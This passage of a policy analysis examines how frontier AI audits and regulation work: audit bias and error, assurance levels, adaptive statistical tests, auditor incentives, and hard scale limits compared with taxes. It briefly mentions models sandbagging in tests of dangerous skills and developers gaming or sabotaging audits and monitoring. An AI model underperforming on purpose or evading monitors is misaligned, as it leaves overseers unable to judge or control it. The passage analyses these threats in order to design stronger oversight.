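The effect depends on the decision rule. A regulator that fully trusts its reference model would set L = 8 both before and after a neutral reading, because it applies no caution that the reading could reduce. A max-min regulator that considers every h from 2 to 8 would stay at L = 2, because an audit with normally distributed error never entirely rules out h = 8.

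### Bias

Now suppose the first audit's reading may be up to 2 too low. A reading of 2 could then mean a true value of 4. The regulator gives the reading half the weight in its new estimate, so guarding against the worst bias raises the estimated mean from 2 to 3. The limit falls from 5.3 to 4.7 (7/1.5).

| Audit with a reading of 2 | Remaining variance | Limit if unbiased | Limit if it may read up to 2 too low |
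|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Error variance 4 | 2 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Error variance 4/3 | 1 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| No random error | 0 | 8 | 6 |

In every row with an audit, a possible bias of 2 halves the gain from the audit. A possible bias of 4 would eliminate the gain, however precise the audit was. With a possible bias above 4, a regulator that relied on a neutral reading would set a tighter limit than it would with no audit.

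Repeating the audit reduces only random error. Three independent audits, each with an error variance of 4, are equivalent to one with a variance of 4/3, so together they raise the limit to 6.4. If all three use a method whose results may be 2 too low, the limit is 5.2, and further audits of the same kind could never raise it above 6. A known bias does not have this effect, because the regulator can subtract it.

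### False alarms and misses

Many audits end in a pass or a fail instead of a number. The auditor can then make two kinds of error: passing a dangerous model (a miss) or failing a harmless one (a false alarm). Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, with h = 8, and the rest are harmless, with h = 2. Suppose also that the auditor misses 20% of the dangerous models and fails 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 170 fail, including 90 harmless ones, and 830 pass, including 20 dangerous ones.

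A regulator that accepted these odds and maximised the average payoff would set a limit of 7.9 after a pass and 5.2 after a fail. Each miss would mean a loss to society of about 17, and each false alarm a loss of about 4. False alarms are 4.5 times as common, so the two errors cause roughly the same total loss. A stricter pass mark would reduce misses but add false alarms, and only better evidence would reduce both.

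The chance that a model that passes is dangerous also depends on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows for frontier AI. With the odds above, about 2% of the models that pass are dangerous. If half of all models were dangerous, 18% of the models that passed the same auditor's check would be dangerous.

### Narrow access and behaviour under test

An auditor can describe accurately what it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A developer has many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and the auditor may see only the safest one. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A company may protect its public service well but leave its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) open to theft, and a thief could run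 the model without the public safeguards. In the running example, if the auditor examines systems that cause only half of the harm, a true h of 4 produces a reading of 2, which is the bias in the table.

An audit can also become out of date, because the developer may change a filter or connect the model to a new tool without changing the model itself. Suppose such changes add 1 to the variance of h each month after the first audit. The limit would have to fall from 5.3 to 4.6 after one month and to 4 after two, when the audit would have lost all its value. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when those conditions change, but there is no agreement yet on how large a change should count.

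Auditors may also disagree about what to measure. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The developer used the same data to argue that its scores met a different standard of fairness. The definition of safety is even less settled, so two competent auditors could report different values of h for the same model.

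A test can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Volkswagen's diesel cars, which Vadlamani and colleagues cite as a precedent, ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. An AI developer might train a model on questions like the auditor's or spend money on looking safe. A model might also underperform in tests of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Because high readings bring restrictions, these distortions mostly lower the reading. Brundage and colleagues recommend secret test questions and planted markers that would reveal whether a developer had trained on them. These precautions make a low reading more credible, but the regulator still doesn't know how large the remaining bias could be.

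### What each assurance level can support

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The researchers call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Main evidence | Example of a conclusion | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Test queries, some internal documents, company statements | Three weeks of testing found no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | Any deliberate concealment; skills that are hard to draw out |
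| 2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Sampled logs, decision records, staff interviews, repeats of internal tests | The developer followed its own release rule for this model | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, accounts of computing use | No hidden training run exceeded an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion among several parties |
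| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident hardware records, surprise inspections, several separate teams | The developer kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the time, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be ready in early and late 2027, respectively, with heavy investment.

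In the running example, moving from level 1 to level 2 mainly reduces random error and catches carelessness. Auditors at both levels assume that the developer is not actively deceiving them, so the possible bias remains. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to reduce this bias. A regulator that allowed a scale of 6.4 because of a thorough level 2 audit would be relying on the developer's honesty as well as the auditor's skill.

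Several of the example conclusions also concern compliance, so even at level 4 the regulator would need a risk model to derive a value of h from them. The levels are a proposal based on practice in other industries, and nobody has tested whether conclusions reached at higher levels are correct more often.

### When the developer can change the model afterwards

A mathematical result shows that an auditor can learn little from questions alone if the developer may later swap the model. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that makes yes-or-no decisions about people in two groups. The auditor wants to know the gap between the groups' approval rates, but can only submit cases and read the answers. After the audit, the platform may switch to any other model of the type it declared, if the new model gives the same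 answers to the auditor's cases.

The auditor's remaining uncertainty is the largest difference in that gap between any two models consistent with the answers. If the platform's models are flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, this equals:

2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried)

If the auditor submits 10% of each group, the platform could later approve everyone else in group A and reject everyone else in group B, or do the reverse. The gap could therefore move by 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, out of a possible 2. The formula depends only on the number of cases from each group, so no way of choosing the cases can do better than random sampling.

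Godinot and colleagues then trained four types of model, with 500 settings in total, on data about students' exam results, reoffending and income. Their audits covered 10% of each dataset. Models that could fit more patterns left more room for manipulation. For the most flexible models, the remaining uncertainty came close to 2 on the student and income data, but the effect was weaker on the reoffending data.

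Random sampling can still measure the model the auditor saw, but it can't ensure that the developer keeps using that model. The result also covers yes-or-no decisions on small tables of data, which are very different from a language model writing software. Its practical lesson probably still applies to frontier models, because they are extremely flexible. An auditor needs a way to check that the model it tested is the one in use, and level 2 of the assurance scheme already includes such a check.

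### Statistical guarantees for adaptive audits

Good auditors test a few cases, see where the system struggles, and test more cases like those. But ordinary statistical tests require the auditor to fix the sample in advance, and an auditor who keeps checking the results and stops when they look bad will eventually fail a sound system. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that remains valid no matter which cases auditors pick or when they stop.

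Their method treats the audit as a series of bets against the claim that the system meets some standard on every sizeable group of cases. Suppose the standard is 90% correct, and the auditor bets that the system is only 60% correct on a chosen group. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. If the system is 90% correct, the stake stays level on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who fails the system once the stake reaches 20 will therefore wrongly fail a system that meets the standard at most 5% of the time. Four wrong answers and six right ones would be enough to fail it, bringing the stake to about 22.

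An auditor can fail a system quickly but needs longer to pass one. In the method of Zhou and colleagues, a system passes when the evidence rejects the claim that the auditor's own search will settle on a failing group within a budget of m cases. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject this claim before the auditor has spent the budget.

They tried the method on simulated systems with a weakness in chemistry questions, running each setting 100 times. The adaptive auditor found the weakness far more often than auditors with fixed plans did, and an auditor who knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 cases. They also applied the method to a language-model system that extracts information about patients' lives from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

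The fixed-plan auditors often passed systems that had a weakness. Each pass was still statistically correct, because it meant only that this auditor would not find a failure. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass approaches proof of general soundness as the budget grows, but only if the auditor would eventually find a failing group whenever one exists.

The method has a more basic limit for catastrophic risk, because the experiments looked for groups that made up at least 5% of cases and the dangerous cases may be far rarer. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 uses, an auditor needs about 3,000 independent tests with no failures. A regulator enforcing a risk ceiling, a cap on the chance of catastrophe per month, would have to allow for this limit too. The guarantee also assumes that the system answers in a test as it would in ordinary use, so it offers no protection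 against sandbagging.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even an honest auditor can produce a biased reading if the developer chooses which audit the regulator sees. Suppose the developer obtains four independent readings, each unbiased with an error variance of 4, and submits the lowest. That reading will be about 2 too low on average, which is the bias that lowered the limit from 5.3 to 4.7. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the auditor itself or by requiring the developer to disclose every audit it commissions.

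Pay creates a subtler pressure. Under a rule like Illinois's that fees must not depend on the result, an auditor can still worry about its next contract or its access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues report that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Auditors of frontier AI may struggle to stay below that because there are so few developers to audit. According to Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, many assessors are also small and have fragile funding, which makes it harder for them to turn down a developer's money.

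Philanthropy removes some of the dependence. AVERI, the institute behind the assurance levels, takes money from several foundations and individuals, but also from the AI Underwriting Company and current and former non-executive staff of frontier developers (Fortune, 2026). Business customers, investors or insurers could also demand audits, or the regulator could pay auditors from an industry levy. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well any of these arrangements works and did not recommend one.

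The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) favours compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own capital. The insurer would therefore have a strong reason to want ordinary harms assessed accurately. This incentive is weaker for a catastrophe, because an insurer can't lose more than the policy covers or more than it owns.

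### Rewards for careful auditors

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) finds that paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can destroy the market for good audits, even though such bounties seem likely to encourage diligence. The paper simulates 50 auditors and 50 AI companies using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy whoever is doing better.

High-quality auditors catch 60% of unsafe companies but earn 1 less than low-quality auditors, which catch none. Companies can tell which kind they face, unlike the government, and some behave safely only when they face a high-quality auditor. With a bounty for catching unsafe companies, a high-quality auditor has nobody to catch among companies that behave safely for it, so it earns −1 while a low-quality auditor earns 0. Auditors then stop investing in quality, and the companies become unsafe again.

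The alternative is to pay every auditor and take the money back from those who are found to have missed unsafe behaviour. Quality costs the good auditor an extra 1, so with a payment of 1.2 it earns 0.2, while the careless auditor loses the payment and earns 0. Any payment above 1 is enough to favour good auditors here. But the government needs its own way to discover violations that auditors missed. If a danger rarely shows itself, the government might not discover them until after a disaster.

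Rewards for auditors can also be too high. In some of the simulated markets, the risk is low and skipping precautions saves a lot of time, so companies stay unsafe even under a good auditor, and society is better off as a result. At a payment of 1.2, auditors stop investing in quality in these markets because they would miss too many violations and lose the money. Above about 2.8, by the study's payoff formulas, investing in quality becomes profitable there too, and auditors then catch and slow down companies whose speed was worth the risk.

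That finding depends on whose losses count. In the basic version, society's welfare is the sum of the companies' payoffs, and a disaster hurts only the company that caused it. When Bova adds harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the technology's benefits, audits improve welfare in many more cases, and the loss from slowing safe projects matters much less. Most of the feared harm from frontier AI would fall on outsiders, so this version seems more realistic. Bova also finds that rewards work less well when only 10 companies compete, and frontier AI has few developers. The study assumes that every company has an auditor, so it leaves open how often to audit and how large fines should be.

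### Private or public auditors

Supporters of private auditing argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private auditors are closer to the technology and that competition should push them to improve. The best-known version is the independent verification organisation, a private body that a government licenses to check developers against safety goals. One advocate, in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner), compares its work to crash-testing a product rather than checking whether the developer kept its promises. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) notes that drug companies don't have the final say on their own clinical trials.

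Governments have begun to try the model. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, and a Connecticut law enacted in spring 2026 lets a state department approve up to five verifiers for a pilot, according to the Institute for Law and AI. In Connecticut, certification would help a developer in court but not fully shield it from liability. The institute objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under these schemes. Verifiers could then win business by being lenient rather than accurate, and a court might still give weight to their certifications.

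Bova sees a different advantage in private auditors. In the simulations, a government regulator with the same 60% detection rate deters more unsafe behaviour than private auditors do, but it also keeps punishing companies in low-risk markets, where private auditors would have stopped investing. The private system does better on balance because it can fail where failure does little harm. This argument is weak if failure might be catastrophic, and Bova treats government monitoring as a necessary complement to private audits.

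Other dangerous industries often divide auditing between public and private bodies. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American auditing regimes and found that public bodies do more when the risk is uncertain, outsiders could suffer severe harm, information is sensitive and claims are costly to verify. In aviation, public bodies help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and public bodies oversee the auditors.

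Frontier AI resembles aviation more closely on most of these points, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model. Private auditors under public oversight would review company governance and security and test models from the outside. Stein and colleagues describe who audits what but do not measure which arrangement prevents more harm. They estimate that a public auditor in the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff. In January 2026, public and private organisations specialising in frontier AI safety testing probably had only a few hundred employees on this work in total.

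## Hard limits compared with taxes

A regulator will know less about a frontier model than the developer does, no matter how good its auditor is. A tax on scale lets the developer use its extra knowledge, because it can scale further whenever it thinks the gain is worth the tax. A hard limit stops the developer at the same point whatever it knows. Economists have often counted this in favour of taxes. Recent theoretical work favours hard limits for technologies that might do great harm, but it depends on assumptions that frontier AI only partly meets, and nobody has tested it on an AI developer.

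### Prices and quantities

If the regulator knows the developer's gain from scale, taxes and limits are interchangeable. In the running example with h = 6, a limit of 4 holds the developer at the best scale for society. A tax of 6 per unit does the same, because it cuts the developer's marginal gain from 10 − L to 4 − L. The only difference is that the developer pays 24 under the tax.

The two policies produce different results when the regulator is unsure of the gain, a problem Martin Weitzman made famous in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Suppose the marginal gain turns out to be 2 higher or 2 lower than the regulator expected, so the best scale is 6 or 2. The tax leads the developer to choose the best scale in both cases, while the limit leaves it at 4 and society loses 2 either way.

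The tax does so well here because every unit of scale does the same harm. Suppose instead that the harm from one more unit is 6 at a scale of 4 and rises by 3 with each unit of scale. The best scale then depends little on the gain and is either 4.5 or 3.5. Under the tax, the developer still chooses 6 or 2, which leaves society 4.5 worse off than the best scale would, while the limit leaves it only 0.5 worse off. Weitzman's general rule is that limits do better when marginal harm rises faster with scale than marginal gain falls. This would apply to a model that becomes dangerous once it acquires a particular skill, but the regulator would need to know roughly at what scale the danger begins.

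In Weitzman's comparison, the regulator sets its policy once and the firm already knows its costs. A frontier developer learns as it builds, and much of what it learns is about harm. A tax uses that knowledge only to the extent that the developer cares about the harm.

### A developer that learns as it builds

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask how to regulate such a developer. In their model, a technology is either safe or harmful. Society always gains from more of a safe technology and always loses from more of a harmful one. Nobody can reverse development. The developer and the regulator start with the same estimate of the probability that the technology is safe. As the developer builds, it sees everything the regulator sees and possibly more, and it decides when to stop.

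The developer is also less risk-averse than the regulator. Its payoff u is an increasing convex function of society's payoff v, so the developer weighs gains more heavily relative to losses than society does. This could be because the developer bears only part of the damage, captures an outsized share of the benefits, or is racing its rivals.

A policy sets a tax for each scale at which the developer might stop, and the tax can depend on what the regulator has learned by then. An infinite tax is a ban. The regulator cares about society's payoff and not about revenue. It does not know what the developer might learn, or how quickly, so it applies the max-min rule to the developer's learning:

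maximise over policies: the minimum over learning processes F and developer preferences U of E[V]

Here E[V] is society's average payoff when the developer stops wherever it likes best. Earlier studies of AI regulation, including one by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, assumed that the developer had no better information than the regulator.

The running example needs two changes to fit the model. The harm per unit is now 0 if the technology is safe and 20 if it is harmful, and the maximum scale is 10. Society's payoff is then 10L − L²/2 in the safe case and −10L − L²/2 in the harmful case. If the chance of harm is p, the best scale is 10 − 20p. With p starting at 40%, the best scale is 2, which gives society an average payoff of 2.

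The developer, unlike in earlier versions of the example, now feels some of the harm. It receives society's full payoff if the technology is safe but bears only half of the loss if it is harmful. Its average payoff at the starting odds is:

0.6(10L − L²/2) − 0.4 × ½ × (10L + L²/2) = 4L − 0.4L²

This is largest at L = 5, so without regulation or further learning, the developer would stop there, and society's average payoff would be −2.5.

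### No tax below the limit and a ban above it

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive sandbox gives the best guarantee. An adaptive sandbox is a limit that the regulator loosens or tightens as it learns, with no extra tax below the limit. The regulator sets the limit where it would stop if it ran the project itself using only its own information, which is a scale of 2 in the example.

The proof first shows that no policy can guarantee more than 2. The developer might never learn anything the regulator doesn't know, and in that case a policy can at best bring the developer to the scale the regulator would have chosen.

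Society never averages less than 2 under the sandbox, whatever the developer learns. If the developer goes all the way to the limit, society gets what it would have got from a regulator in direct control. If the developer stops earlier, it must have had bad news. In the example, it would stop short of 2 only if it put the chance of harm at 57% or more. Society, which bears the whole loss, would want to stop at 2 once the chance reached 40%. So whenever the developer wants to stop, society would want the same if it could see the same evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this holds for every learning process if the developer is less risk-averse than society.

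Taxing units below the limit can weaken the guarantee. With a tax of 4 per unit, a developer that had learned nothing would not build at all, and society would get 0 instead of 2. A subsidy can cause too much development. If the developer learns at the outset that the chance of harm is 70%, it stops at once without a subsidy, but a subsidy of 2 per unit makes it continue to the limit, and society's average payoff is −10.

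A developer that wants to go beyond the limit gives the regulator no such reassurance. It may have good evidence that the chance of harm is only 10%, in which case society would want a scale of 8. But a developer that has learned nothing also wants to go past 2. The regulator can't tell them apart by asking, because both would claim to have good news. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that neither asking for reports nor setting the limit partly at random can raise the guarantee.

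If the technology is safe and the developer knows it, the ban leaves society with 18 at the limit instead of 50. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that regulators don't give up much overall. If the regulator learns quickly, it soon raises the limit. If it learns slowly, they say, even a regulator that maximised its average payoff would impose a hard limit, provided that it took a wide enough range of developers seriously. But their result shows only that this second regulator would set some finite limit. That limit could be far looser than the sandbox, so robust regulation might still give up a lot.

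### A tax on the same developer

Suppose the regulator instead charges a tax of 2.4 per unit of scale. At the starting odds, this is the tax that cuts the developer's scale in the example from 5 to 2, but to calculate it the regulator has to know how much of the loss the developer bears. The table gives the scale the developer chooses when nobody learns anything further, with society's average payoff in brackets.

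| Share of the loss the developer bears | No policy | Tax of 2.4 per unit | Limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 (2) | 0 (0) | 2 (2) |
| Half | 5 (−2.5) | 2 (2) | 2 (2) |
| A tenth | 8.75 (−20.8) | 5 (−2.5) | 2 (2) |

A regulator that knew the share was half would have good reason to prefer the tax. If the developer found out at the start whether the technology was safe, society would average about 28 under the tax and 11 under the limit. But the same tax stops a conscientious developer from building anything and lets a careless one go much too far. The limit gives society at least 2 in every row because the regulator doesn't need to know the developer's preferences to set it. The case for the limit in this example therefore depends heavily on the regulator knowing little about the developer's motives.

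The argument concerns taxes that grow with scale. A flat fee for taking part doesn't change the scale at which the developer stops, unless it drives the developer away. In an early version of *Robust Technology Regulation*, from September 2024, the regulator wanted revenue as well as safety, and the best policy combined a flat fee with a hard quota. The later version moves the revenue motive from the main model to an extension, where the regulator sets a looser limit because it can collect part of the developer's profit. If it valued a unit of revenue as much as a unit of society's payoff, the limit in the example would rise from 2 to about 3.3.

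Some governments may be unable to pass a hard limit. For them, Koh and Sanguanmoo rank one tax schedule above another if it makes the developer more risk-averse, because it then gives a better guarantee. This favours taxes whose rate rises with scale. The more steeply the rate rises, the closer the tax comes to the sandbox, since the developer owes almost nothing up to a certain scale and more than it can afford beyond it.

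### Moving the limit with the regulator's information

The limit has to depend on the regulator's own information because the developer's claims are unreliable. If an audit reduced the regulator's estimate of the chance of harm from 40% to 25%, the limit would rise from 2 to 5. If the estimate rose to 50%, the limit would be zero, but a regulator that learned this too late could only freeze development at its current level.

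The regulator should also take into account what it expects to learn. Suppose that a scale of 3 would reveal to everyone whether the technology was safe. A regulator that ignored this would stop at 2. It would do better to allow 3, then raise the limit to 10 if the technology proved safe and freeze it at 3 otherwise. Society would average 16.2, compared with 2 if the regulator stopped at 2. Allowing the larger scale is worthwhile only if it reveals whether the technology is safe early enough. If this became clear only at a scale of 8, harmful technologies would have done so much damage by then that the average would be −14.8, and the regulator should stay at 2.

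Drug trials are the closest existing practice to the adaptive sandbox. A company gives a new drug to progressively larger groups of people, either the company or the regulator can halt the trial, and the results of each phase determine whether the next can begin. Koh and Sanguanmoo call such technologies transparently learnable, because randomised trials produce steady, comparable evidence. They class AI as opaque, because nobody is sure how much the next model will reveal about later ones. A regulator might then learn nothing unless it pays for its own evidence, and without new evidence the adaptive sandbox is a fixed limit.

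### Weak optimism

Hard limits protect society mainly against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. This occurs when the developer grows more confident because no disaster has happened, and continues even though the regulator would stop on the same evidence.

If there were no limit and the developer had 1,000 technologies like the one in the example, 600 safe and 400 harmful, it would take all of them to a scale of 5. Beyond that point, an accident or a failed test would reveal some of the harmful ones, and the developer would stop those immediately. The safe ones would never produce such a warning.

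Suppose that 100 of the 400 harmful technologies are exposed between scales of 5 and 6. Of the 900 technologies that remain, 300 are harmful, so by Bayes' rule a technology that reaches 6 without a warning has a 300/900 chance of being harmful, or 33%. The table continues the calculation.

| Scale reached without a warning | Harmful technologies left | Chance of harm | Highest chance society would accept |
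|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 40% | 25% |
| 6 | 300 | 33% | 20% |
| 7 | 212 | 26% | 15% |
| 8 | 133 | 18% | 10% |
| 9 | 63 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The warnings in this example arrive at just the rate that keeps the developer willing to continue. At a scale of 8, the chance of harm is 18%, which is the highest the developer will accept. Society would want to stop at anything above 10%. The same gap exists at every scale from 5 until the end.

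All the safe technologies eventually reach 10, and the harmful ones stop at about 7.3 on average instead of 5. Society's average payoff is −10, compared with −2.5 if the developer had learned nothing and stopped at 5. The developer does equally well in both cases. Its learning has lowered society's average payoff by 7.5, even though it interpreted every warning correctly and stopped as soon as it knew of the danger. Under the limit of 2, society's average payoff would have been 2.

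Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this is the worst pattern of learning for society under any policy that leaves the developer less risk-averse than society. A series of warnings timed in a similar way can also make a tax fail. If the developer bears only a tenth of the loss and pays a tax of 2.4 per unit, the warnings can reduce society's average payoff from −2.5 to about −5.3.

It would also not help if the developer expected to learn little. Each further step looks worthwhile given its current estimate of the odds, so a developer that expected to learn nothing more would take the same steps.

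Without a hard limit, losses in the model can be unlimited if the developer's preferences are unknown and the possible harm grows without bound relative to the possible benefit. This can happen even when the difference in preferences is known and small. In one of Koh and Sanguanmoo's examples, people's consumption grows exponentially with scale if the technology is safe and shrinks at the same rate if it is harmful. Society's risk aversion, on a standard scale, is 2. If the developer's is 1.6, society's worst-case payoff levels off at around −3 no matter how far the technology can scale. If it is 1.4, the worst-case payoff has no lower bound. The dividing line of 1.5 comes from the exponential formula and is not an estimate for real developers, whose risk aversion nobody has measured in this way.

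Weak optimism is most plausible for rare and severe harms, where a clean record proves little. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who has written that releasing AI systems gradually and learning from experience is the best way to make them safe. A weakly optimistic developer could honestly describe its conduct that way.

An outside observer can make the same mistake. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) judge that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, partly because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. That is only modest evidence about much more capable systems. Their other reason, that continued scaling has taught people a great deal, is stronger. They published this version of the paper in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. That incident was a warning, but a much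 less conclusive one than the warnings in the model, which settle whether the technology is harmful.

### Why this policy and not another with the same guarantee

Many policies share the sandbox's guarantee when the developer's learning and preferences are both unknown. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a policy has this guarantee if and only if it bans development beyond the point where the regulator would stop and always lets the developer reach that point without paying more tax than it would for stopping sooner. A policy can therefore subsidize the developer for reaching that point.

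The sandbox also dominates these alternatives, meaning that society does at least as well under the sandbox for every learning process and every developer preference, and better for some. It dominates every other "regular" policy with the same guarantee, where a regular policy is one whose tax schedule changes direction no more than once as scale rises. A regular policy with the guarantee can only subsidise development below the limit, and subsidies lead the developer to continue after bad news. If policies may alternate between taxes and subsidies, none of them dominates the sandbox, but the sandbox may not dominate all of them.

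Since Britain introduced a "regulatory sandbox" for new financial products in the mid-2010s, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions have let firms try out products on a limited scale under lighter rules. One study that Koh and Sanguanmoo cite estimates that the British scheme helped new firms raise 15% more capital. They also cite a legal critique by Hilary Allen, who argues that regulators became sponsors of the firms they had selected and helped harmful products such as predatory loans to spread. Koh and Sanguanmoo interpret this as a hidden subsidy below the limit. Their interpretation is plausible, but the critique doesn't test their theorem, and the capital estimate doesn't measure harm. The EU's AI Act also requires member states to set up AI sandboxes, but these are for testing products under supervision and have less power to hold back a frontier developer than the theoretical sandbox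 does.

### Will the regulator keep its word?

A limit has little effect if the developer expects the regulator to abandon it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive sandbox is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never has a reason to replace it partway through.

In the example, if the developer stops at a scale of 1 and refuses to continue without a subsidy, the regulator gains nothing by paying it. A developer stops at that scale only if it puts the chance of harm at 62% or more, and society would want to stop there if the chance were 45%. A developer that stops merely as a tactic therefore gives up profit and gets no concession. The tactic might work against a regulator that was eager for progress.

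Now suppose the developer reaches 2 and asks for a higher limit. It might have excellent private evidence, but it would make the same request if it had learned nothing. The regulator can't rule that out, so it has a reason to keep the limit until its own evidence changes. While the developer is still below 2 and moving, the regulator learns only that the developer hasn't had very bad news, which isn't a reason to change the limit either.

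A subsidised sandbox would tempt the regulator to break its promise by cancelling the rest of the subsidy once the developer had started. Any developer with bad news would then stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive sandbox is the only time-consistent policy with the full guarantee, provided that scale moves in a finite number of steps.

Their definition of time-consistency requires only that no replacement policy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. A regulator that came to trust a particular developer could still expect to gain by raising the limit, and so could a minister who wanted a data centre built before an election. The theorem removes one reason for backing down, but it does not protect the regulator from political pressure.

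### Limits on speed

The sandbox limits how far the developer may go, without regard to time. But a regulator may also learn by waiting, as researchers study existing models or slow side effects appear. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo add time to the model and derive an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the developer can scale up in each period. The cap changes as the regulator learns from scaling or from waiting.

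Scaling up too early can lock in harm, while waiting delays the benefits. Suppose payoffs in the running example arrive in each of two years and count equally, and a year of research has a one-in-four chance of revealing whether the technology is safe. The best limit for the first year is about 0.9. In the second year it rises to 10 if the technology has proved safe, stays at 0.9 if it has proved harmful, and rises to 2 if the research was inconclusive. If the chance of an answer is at least one in two, the best limit for the first year is zero.

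The developer may go more slowly than the limit permits, because it also wants to avoid an irreversible mistake. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this restraint never hurts society on average. The speed limit therefore gives the best worst-case guarantee over the developer's learning and preferences, just as the sandbox does in the model without time. With a finite number of possible scales, it is again the only time-consistent policy that gives this guarantee. The proof covers cases where scaling and waiting interact, such as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for years.

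Time may also make the technology safer, as researchers develop protections and governments pass laws. The model can include this by letting a harmful technology become safe at some rate, which may be slower at larger scales. This changes the best limit, but a speed limit is still the best kind of policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to monitor and enforce them.

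### Testing the assumptions

The most important assumption is that the regulator knows the starting odds. The guarantee covers every way the developer might learn, but it takes the 40% chance of harm as given. If the chance were 20%, the limit in the example would be 6, and at 50% it would be zero. Frontier AI regulators face disagreement about these odds. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that forecasters at the 25th and 75th percentiles differ by a factor of about 100 on AI's extreme risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems support a particular kind of policy, but the regulator needs another method, such as minimax regret or the multiplier rule, to set the number.

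The guarantee also assumes that the developer shares the regulator's starting odds, but it can still hold when they differ. A more optimistic developer behaves like one that bears less of the loss, which the guarantee already allows for, while a more pessimistic developer behaves like one that bears more. In the example, the guarantee holds until the developer's starting odds of harm are more than twice the regulator's. A developer that initially put the chance of harm at 80% would build nothing, and by the regulator's estimate society would get 0 instead of 2. This kind of failure reduces benefits but does not cause a disaster.

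An infinite tax represents mathematically a limit that nobody can break. With real fines, how much a developer expects to gain by breaking the limit depends on its private beliefs. Suppose the chance of detection is one in two. A developer that has learned nothing would gain 3.6 by going from 2 to 5, so a fine of just over 7.2 would deter it. A developer that is certain of safety would gain 32 by going from 2 to 10, so the fine would have to exceed 64. A smaller fine is in effect a price for breaking the limit, and a confident enough developer will pay it whether or not its confidence is justified. The fines in American state laws would be a very low price for a large developer.

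The regulator also has to observe the scale of development. If the developer can hide 60% of it, a reported scale of 2 is really 5, and society is back at −2.5. Hidden scale also escapes a tax, so this problem doesn't favour either policy. Deciding what to measure is harder, because training compute is a poor proxy for danger. In an extension, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator can cap several measures at once, such as computing power and the number of users. That result covers only a regulator that doesn't learn, so it supports a fixed limit but not one that changes in response to audits.

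The basic model has only one developer, but Koh and Sanguanmoo show that it can also represent a race between several. In their race, a disaster hurts every firm equally, and its size depends on the furthest scale any firm has reached. A firm that holds back while others continue gives up profit without making itself safer. All the firms therefore scale as far as the firm with the most to gain from a safe technology would alone, and a single limit on all of them works as before. The result requires the firms to share what they learn about safety and respond to one another immediately. It also requires a regulator with authority over every firm, and no national regulator has authority over all frontier AI developers.

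Finally, the developer in the model chooses only when to stop, and can't spend money to make a harmful technology less harmful. An extension lets the technology become safe through a breakthrough, and the regulator loosens the limit in anticipation, but the chance of a breakthrough doesn't depend on the developer's spending. Real developers choose their safety effort, and a limit may change how much they think is worth paying for. If a strict limit led a developer to cut that effort, the harm per unit would rise, and the scale of 2 that the regulator had calculated would no longer be right.

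## Fines, licences and private information

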